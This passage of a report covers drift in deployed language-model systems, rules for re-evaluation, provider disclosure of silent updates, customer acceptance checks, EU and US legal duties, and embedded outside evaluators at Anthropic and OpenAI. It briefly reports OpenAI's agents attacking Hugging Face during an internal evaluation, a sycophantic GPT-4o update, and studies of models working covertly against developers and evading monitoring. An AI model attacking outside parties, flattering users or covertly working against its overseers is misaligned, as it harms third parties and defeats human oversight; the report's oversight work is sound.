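The fixed set's results may look unchanged only because the set is too small. Suppose a system change raises the failure rate from 2% to 3% on both the fixed set and live answers. With 1,000 fixed questions a week and an alarm at 30 failures, the fixed set has a 53% chance of detecting the change. With 3,500 graded live answers a week and an alarm at 88 failures, the chance is about 96%. In about 45% of weeks, only the live results would raise an alarm, and the company would wrongly start looking for drift. Before using the table, the company should therefore look at the size of both changes and their confidence intervals, or run the fixed set several more times.

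**If both results are worse,** the company should first regrade stored answers from before the alarm to rule out a change in the grader. It can then check the model with a cheap endpoint test and compare the date of the decline with its own change log. Next, it can restore the old prompt, search index and other parts one at a time, rerunning the questions that now fail after each change. If restoring the old index makes the failures disappear, for example, the cause is probably in retrieval.

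**Only the live results are worse.** The company can calculate how much of the rise comes from a different mix of questions. If topic $h$ had share $W_h$ and failure rate $p_h$ before, and $W'_h$ and $p'_h$ now, the total change is

$$\sum_h (W'_h - W_h)\,p_h \;+\; \sum_h W'_h\,(p'_h - p_h)$$

Suppose refund questions grow from 20% to 40% of requests and their failure rate rises from 6% to 9%, while account questions, which make up the rest, still fail 1% of the time. The overall failure rate rises from 2% to 4.2%. At the old failure rates, the change in topic mix would have added 1.0 percentage point, which is input drift. The mix can't explain the other 1.2 points, which come from the higher failure rate on refund questions.

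To explain the remaining 1.2 points, the company can send stored refund questions from before the alarm to the current assistant, in new sessions, and grade the answers by both the old and the current rules. If the answers fail more often than before only under the current rules, the cause is concept drift. If they fail more often under both, the system has changed in a way that the fixed set does not cover. If they do as well as before under both, either customers now ask harder refund questions or the fault occurs only under a condition that is missing from the new sessions.

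The company can separate these last two causes by rerunning recent failed requests, each several times in a new session and several times under its original conditions, including the earlier messages and any pauses. Requests that fail equally often both ways are probably just harder. If they fail mainly under the original conditions, the company has found a conditional failure and can vary one condition at a time. It needs both sets of runs because some requests fail by chance and will often succeed on a second attempt under any conditions.

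Misidentifying the cause of a change can lead to a harmful fix. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites medical imaging research in which confusing a change in the images with a change in disease prevalence led to the wrong recalibration and less accurate predictions. Similarly, if the support company responds to a recall by rewriting its refund instructions, it may break answers that were correct.

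**Only the fixed set is worse.** A person should read the questions that used to pass and now fail. If failures rise from 20 to 30 in 1,000 questions, there are perhaps a dozen or two to read, which takes an hour or two. If most of them are about refunds and the assistant now says "14 days", the reference answers are out of date. If good answers on many topics fail, the grader is the more likely cause. If the answers really are worse, the company should check whether the test program uses the same model, prompt and effort setting as the live assistant.

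A lower score on the fixed set can also reflect a real decline that a change in the mix of live requests hides. If the assistant's failure rate rises by half on every topic while refund questions shrink from 20% to about 7% of requests, the overall live failure rate stays at 2%. The company can detect the decline by comparing live failure rates within each topic, though it may take several weeks to grade enough refund questions.

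## Rules for repeating an evaluation and disclosing changes

An evaluation eventually has to stop counting as evidence. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether to re-evaluate on a schedule or in response to events. A company can also re-evaluate when a quick test shows that the system's behaviour has changed.

### Expiry by date, by declared change and by measured change

An expiry date is the simplest rule, and a sensible date depends on how often systems change. If large changes arrive at random at an average rate of $r$ a year, the chance that there has been none after $t$ years is

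$$P(\text{no change}) = e^{-rt}$$

The two field studies of endpoints described earlier found about 0.86 and 2.4 changes per endpoint per year.

| Age of the evaluation | No change, at 0.86 a year | No change, at 2.4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 82% |
| 3 months | 81% | 55% |
| 1 year | 42% | 9% |

To keep the chance of a change below 10%, an evaluation would have to expire after about 45 days at the lower rate and 16 days at the higher one. These limits are rough because the rates are averages over many providers, some of which changed far less than others, and because a change in a model's answers can be harmless. But the rates leave out the customer's own changes to prompts, search indexes and tools.

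The next table compares the three rules by asking whether each would prompt a new evaluation of the support assistant.

| Event | Expiry after a year | Re-evaluation after a declared change | Re-evaluation after a measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a new model | Only when the year is up | At once | Usually, within days |
| The provider makes a lasting silent update | Only when the year is up | No | If the update affects the test prompts |
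| Misrouting affects 0.8% of requests for a month | Only if the year happens to end that month | Only if someone reports a routing change | Very unlikely |
| The failure rate rises by 0.1 points a week | Only when the year is up | No | After some weeks, against a fixed baseline |
| The company cuts its refund window to 14 days | Only when the year is up | Only if the company counts changes to its own policies | No |

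The last row gives the best reason to keep an expiry date. The assistant's behaviour has not changed in that case, but a scheduled review would at least make someone look at the reference answers again.

Making evaluation results expire after a year does little to catch short faults. The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code lasted 34 days, so a yearly test on a random date would have had a 9% chance of falling within that period. A declared change prompts a test much sooner, but the test must still be good enough to detect the fault. Anthropic tested its 25-word limit for several weeks before release and saw no decline.

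The rules work best together, with a new evaluation due as soon as any one of them requires it. The rule requiring re-evaluation after a declared change works only if the provider announces its changes.

### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measures how much providers tell the public about changes after release. Its scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The paper applies the scorecard to nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It assesses seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, on four separate questions.

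| Property | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that always refers to one fixed version | 5 |
| Publishes a full list of which version each general name refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated for safety | 1 (in part) |
| Lets an outsider link an answer to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

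OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not state which dated API version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced its results. Anthropic comes closest to fully linking its results to a released version, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released model. But some of the report's figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even when a report names the exact version, customers have to trust that the provider is serving the model, prompt and filters it tested.

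General names are even less reliable. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Eight of the nine companies publish a changelog, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot runs.

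Better disclosure is technically possible. The host Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes whenever they do. Old versions stay available, so a tester who records the code can request the same version later, though only the host can see what its servers run. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it serves each model, but the six other hosts do not.

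Contracts can also hinder repeat tests. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or using the service to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think the second kind of term could also cover benchmarking. A company that checks its own support assistant is an unlikely target, but an independent evaluator faces more risk. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for benchmarking done in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop also recommended one, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

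One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The individual answers matter more than the total scores, which ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of a possible 37. A machine-readable changelog earns one point, and so would a verifiable link between an answer and a safety evaluation. Cohere has the highest percentage score, although its terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The scorecard covers only public information, so a low score is not evidence that a company changes its models often or carelessly.

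### Three proposed triggers

Many rules require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- **Capability:** results on a set of benchmarks move beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability appears. The provider has to repeat the full evaluation.
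- **Drift:** answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold. The provider has to update its documentation.
- **Component:** the provider changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It has to disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would have covered several of the changes behind the incidents at Anthropic, such as the lower reasoning effort, the 25-word limit and the load-balancing change that made the misrouting worse. But the list leaves out serving software and hardware, so it might not have covered the wrong setting on TPU servers or the compiler fault. The trigger also requires only disclosure, so a customer would have learned of a load-balancing change without learning that answers had got worse.

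Adding serving software to the list would close that gap, but a large provider may change its servers many times a day, and customers cannot run a full evaluation after each logged change. They could use the log mainly to find the cause after an alarm, which would still save days of work.

The other two triggers depend on what the provider measures. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process in April 2025, so a capability trigger based on the tests it did run would probably not have flagged the GPT-4o update. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could tune their systems to the chosen prompts while behaviour changes on other prompts. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving trusted outsiders a private set. They offer no tested thresholds, so it is still unclear how to balance false alarms against missed changes.

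### Compatibility checks by the customer

A customer can set its own conditions for accepting an update. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Write a "production contract" that states what the system must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement.
2. Group the test prompts by risk, and run each prompt several times.
3. Compare the result for each group with its threshold.
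4. If any group falls short, hold the update for review. The company can then change its prompts or workflow, or switch to a fallback, and test again.

In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce valid JSON (a structured text format) every time, and commit no security violations. Separate thresholds matter because a new model can do better on average but worse at one essential task. The support company might set one threshold for refund answers and another for order lookups.

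The thresholds mean little without a sample size. With 20 tests, "more than 95%" requires 20 passes. A system that succeeds 90% of the time would be accepted in 12% of checks, and one that succeeds 98% of the time would be rejected in a third of them. With 200 tests, the first system would pass less than 1% of the time and the second 99%. A requirement of 100%, however, becomes harder to meet as the company adds tests. A system that produces valid JSON 99.9% of the time would fail 18% of checks with 200 tests and 63% of checks with 1,000.

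There is little evidence for the method. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models through the web interface, collecting the answers by hand. Database and authentication code stayed stable across models, while structured output varied more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra metadata, which could break software that reads it. These results show that grouping the tests can reveal where models differ, but the study involved no working product, so it does not show that the checks would have prevented a failure in one.

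They also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggest a silent infrastructure change. Random variation is at least as likely an explanation. They cannot tell which is right from so few runs on a web interface that doesn't show the exact version. They are also mistaken to cite the fall in GPT-4's directly executable code from 52% to 10% as drift "without any version change", since Chen and colleagues compared two separately named versions.

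A company that uses a provider's model can hold back an update only if the old version remains available. If the company has pinned a version, it can test the new model while its customers keep using the old one. After a silent update, the new model is already answering customers when the check runs, so the check can only detect problems that customers may already have encountered. The company then needs a tested fallback, such as another provider's model or a queue for human staff.

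### Legal duties

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act of 2024, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life under a written plan. The system also needs a new conformity assessment, the check it must pass before it goes on the market, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

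A provider therefore has to judge whether a change affects compliance, which may require a test. Drift caused by the outside world is not a modification, so only the monitoring duty would cover it. An ordinary customer-support assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Abraham and Bucknall point out that, for general-purpose models, European Commission guidance offers an indicative threshold based on computing power. The threshold applies mainly to further training, and a new system prompt or filter uses almost no computing power.

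The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise some changes to AI medical devices in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider documented the changes at the first assessment.

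Such a plan gives the maker a reason to choose tests and thresholds before it knows the results. But the maker has to control its own updates. If a device relied on a rented model, the provider could update the model and take the device outside the plan without the maker's knowledge.

Other rules use a fixed interval. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and New York City's bias audits of hiring tools are valid for a year. The city's experience suggests that an annual rule can fail before any audit is due for renewal. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The law gives employers much discretion over whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had found one case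 of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Periodic audits and embedded evaluators

A periodic audit has a defined question and an end. Auditors can spend weeks on one subject, publish what they examined and leave before they become part of the organisation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for instance, assessed the main claims in one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, partly by checking whether the report gave enough information to support them. The review states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out certain non-public evidence. Readers know what the review covers, but it describes the evidence for one report and does not cover later changes.

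Outside auditors also address the problem that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence put it at the 2024 workshop. But some auditors are more independent than others. In New York City, the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its staff and internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model shortly before release is too late. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, well before any such test. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and that an outsider who only sends prompts cannot examine those procedures. Apollo was seeking this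 kind of work at the time, but that does not undermine its point about timing.

The same reasoning applies to faults after release. An evaluator inside Anthropic in August 2025 could have seen the load-balancing change on the day it happened, but might not have recognised its effect. Anthropic's own engineers had complete access and still did not immediately connect the change with bad answers.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". The arrangements that followed vary widely. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

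| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
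| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Access on this scale is expensive and covers only part of a large developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about workload is reasonable. METR's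 staff also do not have access to customer data or details of the model's architecture. Without customer data, they would struggle to find a fault that appears only in real conversations.

Evaluators can have commercial ties to the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address the same concern.

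Control over publication is another difficulty. Both developers can ask for redactions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. This delay protects users from attackers who would exploit an unfixed weakness, but the public may read about a fault only after it is gone, as happened with Anthropic's misrouting. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

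Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale notes that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

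The dispute grew in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo's right to describe the restrictions placed on it is valuable here, because readers could easily mistake a report that finds no problem in one part of one training run for a report on the whole model.

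These programmes are also less continuous than the word "embedded" suggests. Apollo's runs for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, so they would miss a change made the month after they finished, just as any periodic auditor would. OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. None of the four has the stated task of checking whether the model customers reach today is the one OpenAI evaluated.
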